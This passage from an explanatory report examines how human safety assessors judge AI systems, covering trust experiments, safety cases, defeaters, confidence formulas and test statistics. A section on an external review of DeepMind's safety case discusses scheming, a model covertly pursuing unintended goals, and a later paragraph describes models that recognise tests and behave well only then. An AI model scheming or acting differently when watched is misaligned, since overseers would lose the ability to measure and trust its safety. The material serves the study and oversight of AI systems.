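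The way a review frames its question could also affect the assessor's attitude. Appreciation was stronger in studies where each participant saw only the AI or only the human than in studies where participants saw both. An assessor who has to say whether a machine is safer than the people who now do the job is comparing the two, so she may be less favourable than someone who looks at the machine alone.

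### Dutch civil servants and a disputed score

Public officials are closer to assessors than online volunteers are, because they apply rules on behalf of other people and answer for the result. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens and one with civil servants. Participants imagined that they sat on a school's board and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's performance. Half of the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants did. Everyone read that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

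The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two sources always conflicted. The experiments gave no clear sign that people defer to machines. Participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score about as often when the score came from an algorithm as when it came from consultants. In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, 11.5 percent followed the algorithm and 11.9 percent the consultants. In the second, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About four in five participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

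These results are evidence against a general habit of obeying algorithms, but they don't show that people judged the algorithm correctly. The teachers were fictional, so there was no right answer. Ignoring the score might have been a mistake if it had been 95 percent accurate, and participants ignored it just as often when it came from consultants. They may have found a description of a teacher's work more convincing than a number. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that most evidence of automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare, where people have long worked with reliable machines. They warn that officials may become more deferential as they get used to AI.

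The second experiment also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname instead of a typically Dutch one. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6 percent the teacher with the Dutch name. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, because it is statistically significant only if one assumes the direction of the effect in advance. The algorithm did not widen the gap, which was, if anything, larger when the score came from consultants.

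Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other bodies. They happened to do so in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had selected benefit claims for checking with a learning algorithm that took nationality into account, and officials had wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of fraud.

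The civil servants followed the score in 4.8 percent of cases when it came from an algorithm and in 8.6 percent when it came from consultants. They were also less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name than the one with the Dutch name, by 5.0 to 8.3 percent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both results mainly to the scandal, which a third of the participants mentioned when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the algorithm and the consultants was small and not statistically significant. Some participants may also have favoured the teacher with the Moroccan name because they wanted to look fair, as the survey panel belonged to the government.

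An assessor who starts work on a new driving system a month after another company's car has killed someone may well be more suspicious at first than a colleague who did the same job a year earlier. Some of that suspicion is reasonable if the two systems share a design, but much less of it is if they share only the label "AI". The stereotype result suggests that a developer's reputation could also bias assessors. An assessor might accept an AI assistant's warning about a developer she already dislikes but check the same warning carefully when it concerns a developer she respects. This is a guess, because no participant in these experiments assessed a company.

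### Cadets identifying aircraft

Unlike the Dutch experiments, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) used a task with right answers. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were under 26 and had been to university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could change their answer.

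In the easier trials, where participants could have checked the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public did so 9.0 percent of the time. These appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gives 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The public had more reason to defer, since they had identified only 52 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, about what guessing would achieve, while the cadets had identified 77 percent. But the difference remains after the model accounts for practice scores.

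Kahn and colleagues also report that participants rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's, which they call algorithm aversion. These figures are hard to accept as a measure of aversion. If only about half of the advice was correct, people kept their first answer in about nine in ten of the trials where the AI was right. Many of them must have already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The study is therefore much better evidence about following bad advice than about refusing good advice.

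Cadets changed their minds in 8.5 percent of trials when the recommendation came from a source that had "undergone extensive testing", and in 4.6 percent when the source was still being tested and trained. Whether the source was an AI or a human made almost no difference. One would want a safety assessor to respond this way, although the cadets had only a sentence about testing to go on and no results to examine. The matched public sample switched at nearly the same rate however much testing the source had undergone.

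The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to think it had many beneficial uses, but also more likely to worry about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. People can evidently be enthusiastic about AI in general and still be cautious about a particular output.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain their results but say they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar to millions of people. The cadets all attended one American institution, and 72 percent of them were men, compared with 43 percent of the public sample.

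### Polish regulators and the pull of no decision

Very few experiments have recruited people who work for regulators. *Implications of behavioural economics for public regulation* (Szkudlarek, 2025) surveyed 107 staff of Poland's telecommunications regulator, 157 staff of its energy regulator and 102 people with no professional link to regulation. All three groups made hypothetical regulatory decisions, but none of these involved giving a safety approval, judging a learned system or taking advice from one. The answers show how regulators react to risk and change in general, which could shape how they react to AI.

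In one scenario, participants chose between an option with known probabilities and one with unknown probabilities. About 88 percent of the officials avoided the unknown probabilities, as did 89 percent of the other participants. This aversion could put learned systems at a disadvantage. Suppose an older device misses 8 percent of tumours, and the evidence on a new classifier suggests a rate between 2 and 10 percent, with 6 as the best estimate. An assessor who dislikes unknown odds may prefer the old device, even though the classifier would probably miss fewer tumours.

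Officials were more likely than other participants to avoid a decision when they could. Offered a choice between a decision with uncertain results and no decision, 55 percent of the telecommunications officials and 35 percent of the energy officials chose no decision, compared with 17 percent of the other participants. Officials were also more cautious when two options had the same average result but one could turn out much better or much worse. The safer option was chosen by 69 percent of the telecommunications officials and 78 percent of the energy officials, but only 47 percent of the others. In *Decisions under Risk and Uncertainty Conditions*, Szkudlarek (2021) had already found the same attachment to the status quo among senior managers of telecommunications regulators in Poland and other European countries.

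This attachment can make regulators cautious about deciding, which is different from being cautious about harm. Its effect on safety depends on what happens if nobody acts. Before a product reaches the market, making no decision keeps it out, so an assessor who puts off decisions is in effect strict. Once a product is in use, making no decision leaves it there, so the same assessor may be too lenient and slow to withdraw a system after worrying reports.

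Szkudlarek, Budziewicz-Guźlecka and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an element of digital transformation*, used further answers from the same officials to consider how their offices might adopt AI. The officials' preference for the status quo depended heavily on how the researchers described a change. When the description was negative, about 72 percent of the officials at each regulator preferred to leave things as they were. When it was positive, the figure was 51 percent at the telecommunications regulator and 57 percent at the energy regulator. When it was positive and also said that other offices had made the change, the figures fell to 8 and 15 percent.

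An assessor can have good reasons to follow other agencies. If five regulators have each examined a classifier and approved it, a sixth has learned something important. But if four of them copied the first, the sixth may count one examination as five. A developer who wants the assessor to start with a favourable view has an incentive to mention foreign approvals early and often. The assessor can avoid this double-counting by asking what each agency tested and whether it saw evidence the others did not.

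Szkudlarek also compared officials' ratings of their own competence with their answers to questions about regulation. At the telecommunications regulator, 45 percent rated themselves above average and then answered incorrectly, and at the energy regulator 24 percent did. None of the other participants, who had never worked in regulation, rated themselves above average. In the logic experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, people who overrated their own performance made less use of correct AI advice. If that holds for officials, some of the resistance to AI in regulatory offices could come from officials' confidence in themselves rather than their views about machines.

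### From these groups to safety assessors

The results on labels generalise poorly from one group to another. Labelling advice as algorithmic gave it a clear advantage among online volunteers, almost none among cadets, and a disadvantage among Dutch officials after a scandal. An agency therefore has no good reason to assume that its staff start out too trusting or too suspicious. The reluctance to make uncertain decisions is more likely to generalise to safety agencies, because it appeared among professional regulators and was much weaker among other people. But this finding comes from two Polish offices that supervise markets, and safety agencies may recruit different people and train them differently.

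Fear of blame could push an official's starting attitude in either direction. Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats’ Preferences for the use of AI*, set out to test this on municipal officials in Germany and Switzerland and were still collecting data in April 2026. They expect officials to resist AI that exposes them to liability, but to hand AI the decisions that could provoke a public backlash, because they can then say that the machine made them. An assessor who approves a product cannot shift the blame this way, since her own name is on the approval. She may therefore be wary of a learned system that she has to approve but willing to rely on an AI tool that recommends a verdict.

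An agency could measure its own staff's starting attitudes with a simple experiment. It could give assessors copies of an old test report, half describing the product as a learned system and half as conventional software, and ask each assessor for the probability that the product is unsafe. A gap between the two groups would not prove bias, because learned systems fail in less predictable ways, so the same test results may justify less confidence in them. But the assessors would have to explain how large the gap should be, and the agency could compare their answer with how often each kind of product has failed.

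## Reading the developer's safety case without being led by it

An assessor will often first encounter a learned system through its safety case, a document in which the developer argues that the system is safe. Safety cases grew out of industrial disasters, including the fires at the Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957 and on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Railways, nuclear plants and defence projects now use them routinely, and some AI developers have begun to write them.

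### Claims, argument and evidence

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a small example of a safety case for an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Other documents define which pump this is and what counts as routine use, and "adequately safe" means that every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The developer then splits the top claim into one smaller claim for each known hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. In a full case, the developer keeps splitting claims until a test result or other evidence can support each one directly. Many developers draw the result as a tree of boxes, most often in Goal Structuring Notation.

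The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and it is almost never a proof. Good evidence about the pump's three listed hazards supports the top claim only if there are no others, and the list omits electric shock, for example. Hawkins kept the list short for illustration, but a reviewer who works through a real developer's headings one by one could also miss a hazard that the developer left out.

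Hawkins also recommends keeping two kinds of argument apart. A risk argument is about the system, for example that an alarm sounds when the insulin runs out. A confidence argument gives reasons to believe the risk argument, for example that competent people tested the alarm. When developers mix the two, the case becomes long and rambling, and readers struggle to find the part about danger.

### A document written to reach one conclusion

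A safety case can mislead both its writers and its readers. A developer who sets out to show that a system is safe is at risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who starts from the developer's list of hazards is at risk of the same bias and also of anchoring, in which a first number or idea pulls later judgements towards it.

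The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Hawkins quotes his verdict that the aircraft's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers, and Haddon-Cave concluded that proper care over it would have saved the aircraft. In Hawkins's summary, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes similar criticisms of safety cases in general. She objects that their authors look for evidence for a conclusion they have already reached, and that many treat the case as paperwork and write it after finishing the design, when it can no longer affect the design.

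Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject the charge that developers only ever produce them at the end of a project, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hawkins replies that a good case records doubts about its claims. In his method, the developer treats each claim as something to test, proposes an argument for it, and then looks for challenges before going down to the next level. The developer records the challenges and the answers to them in the case.

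Other safety engineers have questioned whether safety cases are linked to confirmation bias. In the exchange *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin (2014) said that such a link would be worrying if it were true, but that people use "safety case" for many different things, each of which would have to be examined separately. White (2014), who had written several safety cases, agreed that authors start out intending to argue that the system is safe, but doubted that this counts as bias.

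A safety case gives the assessor a one-sided selection of evidence, whether its author was biased or merely doing a job, so she should ask how likely she would be to receive such a document if the system were unsafe. Suppose she starts with a 20 percent probability that the system is unsafe. If 95 percent of safe systems and 60 percent of unsafe ones come with a persuasive safety case, then receiving a persuasive one should lower her estimate only to about 14 percent. To lower it further, she needs evidence that the developer of an unsafe system would have had trouble producing.

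### What experiments have tested

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether notation affects how people structure their arguments. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) cites it as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias, because engineers who use it set out to find an argument that the system is safe. The experiment was about writing safety cases, so it does not settle whether one notation misleads reviewers more than another.

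The 2019 paper also describes how BlackBerry QNX prepared six safety cases between 2010 and 2016 for its operating system, which is used in safety-critical products. All six satisfied auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company's engineers instead listed every reason they could think of why the system might be unsafe and tried to eliminate each one. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed.

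One of these involved an automatic check whose results programmers had to publish whenever they submitted code for review. When engineers asked whether programmers followed this rule, the answer had always been yes. But when they asked whether anyone could remember a time the rule had not been followed, some programmers recalled that people did not always publish new results after revising their code. These programmers had worried about this for some time but had not had a good opportunity to mention it.

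This is a company's account of its own work and has no comparison group, so extra effort may explain part of the result. Some of the problems were also trivial. Still, Hobbs concedes that ordinary audits could have found the examples in the paper and did not. An assessor can use the reworded question without extra work.

The closest controlled evidence on readers comes from *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Participants checked an AI's answers to hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, knowing that the AI was usually but not always right. They were taking advice rather than judging a system or reading a safety argument.

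In the first of two experiments, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, with help from a language model whose initial answers were right on three. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. They got 73 percent right and the others got 69 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the model's own 75 percent. On the questions that the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments did better, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. But the final probabilities from people who had read both arguments had worse Brier scores, probably because the model was usually right and people who confidently deferred to it did well. If the same holds for safety cases, making reviewers read the opposing argument will help most where developers are often wrong.

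In the second experiment, which gave people more time, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For every question they stated a probability, read the AI's answer and reasoning, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. On average, the research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong, including in a group that earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's statements, whether or not it was relevant to the final answer.

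An assessor could make the same mistake by checking the facts in a safety case, finding them accurate and concluding that the system is safe. But the experiment does not show how much of the error came from seeing the AI's answer first, because everyone in both randomised groups saw it. Ten other people who worked without AI were right 73 percent of the time, about as often as those groups, so some of the wrong answers may have been hard to disprove online.

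No published controlled experiment appears to have given professional reviewers safety cases with known flaws and counted what they missed. One partial substitute is an experiment by Cyra and Górski, described in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), in which 31 Master's students rated the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale. When the students rated the same argument twice, their two ratings typically differed by between 0.6 and 1 point. This difference measures the students' consistency, which doesn't show whether their ratings were correct.

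For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases. To gain confidence in a case, the interviewees relied mainly on review by colleagues, checklists and deliberate searches for doubts. Interviews cannot show whether any of these practices makes a reviewer more accurate.

### Defeaters and counter-cases

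Safety engineers call a specific doubt of this kind a defeater, a reason that would weaken or overturn a step in the argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose developer claims it can fly safely in the current wind. One defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. This is more useful than general unease because the developer can measure the wind at altitude, limit the drone's height or admit that the claim is too broad.

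The earlier X-ray classifier example illustrates the three kinds of defeater that Hobbs describes. The developer claims, based on eleven images from portable bedside machines, that the classifier meets the 90 percent standard on those machines too. Suppose each image shows a collapsed lung and the classifier found all eleven.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, a hospital that tried the classifier might report that it missed six of 30 collapsed lungs on portable images. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, the person who chose the eleven images may have left out the blurred ones. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. For example, a classifier that finds only 80 percent of collapsed lungs would still find all of a random eleven about 9 percent of the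 time (0.8^11 ≈ 0.09). The developer could largely remove this doubt by testing the classifier on 29 suitable images without a miss, because a classifier below the 90 percent standard would do that less than 5 percent of the time.

A counter-case combines such doubts into a full argument against the developer's conclusion, with its own evidence. The assessor might claim that nobody has justified using the classifier on portable machines, and give three supporting reasons:

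- 40 percent of the chest X-rays in the hospitals that plan to buy it come from portable machines
- all eleven test images came from one machine
- in the developer's own tests, the classifier did worse on blurred images, and portable images are more often blurred

The developer might have dismissed any one of these points, but together they describe a common use of the product for which there is almost no evidence. The counter-case does not show that the classifier is unsafe on portable machines. Showing that would require evidence of how many collapsed lungs it misses on those machines.

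Engineers disagree about what a developer gains by answering a defeater. Diemert and colleagues describe one view that this only restores the confidence the argument had before anyone raised the doubt, and another that finding and resolving doubts should add to confidence. One proposed score is the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, such as 18 out of 20. But a developer can improve this score by raising and resolving many easy doubts.

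Gohar and colleagues also worry that developers could game the process. They drew on 46 papers to list 16 things that a record of a defeater should include, such as who raised it, why someone dismissed it and what risk remains. They propose a standard card for recording these, but have not yet tested whether it helps reviewers.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how reviewers examined a frontier model's safety case. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all, on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had much less contact with the developer than METR had in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began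 and was able to comment on their draft.

DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind first argued that a model would need both a very high level of stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet this requirement.

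The reviewers first read the case separately, without a set procedure, and wrote down their doubts. Together, their notes touched on many of the faults that the team later worked out in detail, and the reviewers could see that the case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety engineering noticed more. The team had spent the previous week studying how safety cases should be built, so the reading was not entirely naive.

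The team then carried out a structured review, which lasted about six weeks and used a method called Assurance 2.0. They started with the scope of the case. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on the model's release or meant it as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The main claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the argument was only about scheming.

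Two reviewers then took one branch each, listed the defeaters and criticised each other's work. The published list contains 20, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. DeepMind neither resolved those ten nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable, so recording doubts is not enough to make a case good. A frank list of limitations can make a reader trust the author more, so an assessor should check what the developer did about each item.

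The reviewers also checked the sources. DeepMind's diagram cited "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that appealed to past experience. They offered counterexamples, including the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 without anyone needing special skill at hiding what they were doing.

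The team also asked how much more likely each test result would be if the claim it was used to support were true than if it were false. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on one task, so the team counted only about three distinct tests. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model did poorly on this kind of test and weak evidence that it lacked situational awareness in real use.

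The two people who did this weighing exercise found that it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful. The team recommends it only if there is time. The team was more positive about counter-cases, which it sees as a way to find new doubts and give the developer something specific to answer. It wrote three, arguing that the tests could not support the conclusion, that DeepMind had assumed effective human oversight without demonstrating it, and that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it.

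Analysing the risks independently took a lot of time, but the reviewers thought it deepened their understanding and kept them from adopting the developer's view, or one another's. They recommend that each reviewer form an opinion alone before the group discusses the case. The team did not score its overall confidence in the case because it saw little point in scoring an argument with so many open defeaters. If it had been in closer contact with the developer, it might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

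When the reviewers compared their first notes with the finished analysis, they found several significant points they had never developed. For example, they had noted that the safety case treated an ability as something a model either has or lacks, and that it covered whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. A structured procedure can therefore lose good observations unless someone goes back to the original notes.

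The review is evidence that outsiders can find serious gaps in a published argument. It cannot show that this method finds them better than another, because no second team reviewed the same case with a different method and nobody knows all the faults the case contains. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, also co-created Assurance 2.0. The team applied the standards for a deployment decision, so some of its criticisms may be unfair if DeepMind only meant to publish research.

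The reviewers also tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as Leveson recommends. This counteracts a developer's bias towards approval, but it may simply make reviewers stricter. To find out, an agency would have to give the same instructions to people reviewing sound safety cases and count how many of those cases they reject.

### Putting a number on confidence

An assessor with a 5 percent acceptance threshold needs a probability, which a list of defeaters does not provide. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed formulas that turn ratings of individual pieces of evidence into a single figure for the whole argument. Graydon and Holloway, who work at NASA, examined twelve of these formulas and found counterexamples to nine. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce, and the third had one that did not allow a fair test.

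One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples is a system with 21 hazards. The formula rates each claim on how sufficient the evidence is, how insufficient it is and how uncertain it is. With good evidence for every hazard, the main claim gets a sufficiency of 0.801. They then supposed that the evidence for one hazard was terrible, with a sufficiency of 0.05. The main claim's sufficiency fell only to 0.765, which still counts as acceptable, because the good evidence for the other 20 hazards outweighed the terrible evidence for that one.

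Merging 19 of the well-supported hazards into one lowered the score from 0.765 to 0.079, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed. The verdict therefore depended on how the author had divided up the list. A different formula gave 90 percent confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was almost certain that the list of hazards was complete, and still gave 86 percent when the analyst was almost certain that it was incomplete.

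Graydon and Holloway accept that these may be extreme cases and that the formulas may work well on ordinary arguments, but point out that nobody has shown this. In one survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a formula would make assessments more accurate, but they had only watched a presentation about it. *A Probabilistic Model of Belief in Safety Cases* proposes a later method and applies it to situations in which earlier ones gave unrealistic values. Realistic values in those situations would remove an objection but would not show that the new figures are accurate. The practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed preferred to assess confidence without numbers.

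Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to frontier AI in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They examined part of an argument that an AI system would not give meaningful help to cyberattackers. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. Reaching 95 percent overall then requires about 99.3 percent for each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95), and 95 percent for each gives only about 70 percent overall. Adding up the doubts about each component, which gives the worst case without assuming independence, also requires about 99.3 percent for each.

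Multiplication avoids the first fault that Graydon and Holloway found, because one very weak component pulls down the whole result. But the result can still depend on how the author divides the argument. An assessor who feels 99 percent sure about a claim may feel just as sure about each of the 20 smaller claims within it, and multiplying those 20 confidence levels gives only 82 percent. Barrett, Fox and colleagues note that an argument with several independent lines of support for the same claim might do better than one in which every step must hold.

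Barrett, Fox and colleagues also tried to make the individual figures less subjective with the Delphi method, in which experts usually give separate estimates, see one another's reasoning anonymously and revise their answers over several rounds. They used language models in place of the experts, partly so that others could reproduce the results. Reproducibility is useful, but Graydon and Holloway had already pointed out that a method that always produces medium confidence is perfectly repeatable and gives the assessor no information. Copies of a model may also share a mistaken assumption, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

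Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is wrong one time in 20. Anyone can check the forecaster's past predictions against the weather on many days. Frontier developers have published few safety cases, and severe harm should be rare even if many of the arguments are poor, so assessors have almost no record of how often claims made with 95 percent confidence turn out to be right. When Barrett and a different team reviewed DeepMind's case, they reported their judgements in words such as "weak" and "moderate" because, they explained, numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

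A system can be safe even when the argument for it fails, so the probability that the argument is sound, however well estimated, differs from the probability that the system is safe. Suppose that 20 percent of similar systems are unsafe, that a sound argument would practically guarantee safety, and that a failed one would leave the assessor at her initial 20 percent. If she is 95 percent confident in the argument, her probability that the system is unsafe is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent. If she is 70 percent confident, it is 6 percent, which is just above her threshold.

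Rough numbers can still help the assessor decide what to ask next. Hobbs mocks a calculation that starts from guesses of "about 60%" and ends with a confidence of 78.73662772635%, but regrets that arguments without numbers make it hard to see which evidence matters most. The assessor can change one estimate at a time and see whether her verdict changes. If lowering her confidence in the portable images from 95% to 80% would turn an approval into a rejection, and the same drop in her other estimates would not, she should ask the developer for more portable images first.

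## Forming a view from test results and demonstrations

The most persuasive evidence in a safety case is often a long series of tests without a failure. Such a record can show that the failure rate is probably below a certain level, which depends mainly on the number of tests, but it can't show that the system never fails.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent of one another and representative of real use. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5 percent likely:

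(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials the bound is about 1 percent, and it takes about 30,000 clean trials to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If one trial fails, it takes about 47,000. The approximation is slightly too high for very short records. For the eleven portable X-rays in the earlier example, it gives 27 percent, while the exact bound is 24 percent.

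Short tests let bad systems through. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 uses, a system that fails ten times as often has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. The limit may also be less strict than it sounds. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 requests and handles a million requests a day will fail about 100 times a day.

Repetitive tests weaken the bound. Suppose a developer reports 30,000 clean trials, but they consist of 300 questions, each asked in 100 slightly different wordings. If the system always gets all the wordings of a question right or all of them wrong, the test really has only 300 trials, and the bound is 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent.

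Unrepresentative tests can do as much damage. Suppose the X-ray classifier finds the collapsed lung in all 3,000 test images, which suggests that it misses at most 0.1 percent. If only 30 of those images came from portable machines, it could still miss almost 10 percent on such machines. In hospitals where 40 percent of images come from portable machines, the overall miss rate could then be close to 4 percent. *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*, by He, Bharos and Gadiraju, similarly warns that a model's results on one dataset are an unreliable guide to its performance on different kinds of data.

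More testing may not help if a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises 95 percent of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in one out of 100 real tasks or unrecognised tests. It would have about a 61 percent chance of completing 1,000 test trials without a failure. The formula would then put its failure rate below 0.3 percent, although the real rate is 1 percent. If the model recognised every test, even a million clean trials would show only how it behaves in tests. This is a practical concern because Transluce found that models answer slightly more cautiously when the user seems to work for an AI company.

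### Stated accuracy and a short trial

An assessor often has both a developer's figure from a large test and her own experience with the system. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied how people combine the two. Their participants, members of the public recruited online, took a model's advice but did not have to decide whether anyone else should use the model.

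In the first experiment, 1,994 people read information about 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw the model's answer and could change their own. Some participants read that the model had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of the time on earlier data, and others got no figure. Halfway through, everyone learned how accurate they and the model had been so far. For every participant, the model had been right on 16 of the first 20 dates, or 80 percent.

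Before this feedback, people switched to the model's answer more often if they had read that it was 90 or 95 percent accurate. The stated accuracy explained about 6 percent of the variation in how often people switched. After the feedback, it still had an effect but explained only 1.4 percent of the variation. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference in either half.

In a second experiment, 757 people saw the model get either 55 or 100 percent of the first 20 dates right. Among those who saw it get 55 percent right, people who had read "90 percent" no longer followed it measurably more than people who had read "60 percent". The stated figure still mattered to people who had seen a perfect performance. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated figures of 50 and 90 percent. This larger gap affected reliance even after a poor performance, so a developer's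 claim may still influence people who have seen a system do badly.

An assessor can reasonably give some weight to her own trial, but 20 cases are very few. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a long-run accuracy between about 56 and 94 percent. Suppose the developer's figure of 95 percent comes from 500 cases. If the assessor's 20 cases were of the same kind, pooling all 520 would lower the estimate only to 94.4 percent. But a system that is 95 percent accurate would get 16 or fewer out of 20 less than 2 percent of the time, so she should also ask whether her cases differ from the developer's. If hers come from the hospitals that will use the system, they may be the better guide.

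Yin and colleagues also looked at why people changed their minds after the feedback. People followed the model more in the second half of the first experiment, even if they had read that it was 95 percent accurate and then learned that its accuracy was only 80 percent. Only 3.4 percent of them had done as well as the model. This best fits the idea that people compared the model's performance with their own, although the researchers had not planned this analysis and found one exception.

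Comparing a system's performance with one's own makes sense when deciding whose answer to use, but it can mislead an assessor. An assessor who is not a radiologist would probably do worse than a classifier that finds 80 of 100 collapsed lungs, so she may be impressed by it even though the standard requires 90. Trying the task herself helps her understand it, but her own score shouldn't affect her verdict.

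A clearer explanation of an accuracy figure may not change how people use it. In He, Buijsman and Gadiraju's *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (2023), familiar analogies helped people understand a system's accuracy but did not necessarily improve how they relied on the system.

### Judging a system by whether it agrees

People trying a system sometimes cannot tell which of its answers are right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, suspected that people then treat their own confident answers as the truth. They first had 315 people make predictions about speed dates, to find dates on which most felt confident and gave the same answer. New participants then predicted the outcomes of 20 such dates with help from a model that agreed with the usual answer on 40, 70 or 100 percent of them. Nobody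 received information about the model's accuracy.

On ten further dates, people relied more on a model that had agreed with them more often. In a second experiment, participants learned the model's accuracy on the first 20 dates before continuing. Their reliance then depended mostly on that accuracy and no longer on agreement. In a third experiment, disagreeing with the model on dates they felt sure about reduced people's reliance only if most of their agreements with it had also been on such dates.

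Agreement is useful evidence if the person judging is usually right. Suppose an assessor answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *a*, a system does so with probability *m*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agreement) = *am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*).

If the assessor is right 90 percent of the time, she will agree with a 95 percent accurate system on 86 percent of questions and with a 70 percent accurate one on 66 percent. She can then tell them apart with a moderate number of questions. If she is right only 55 percent of the time, the figures are 54.5 and 52 percent, and she learns almost nothing from how often she agrees with each system.

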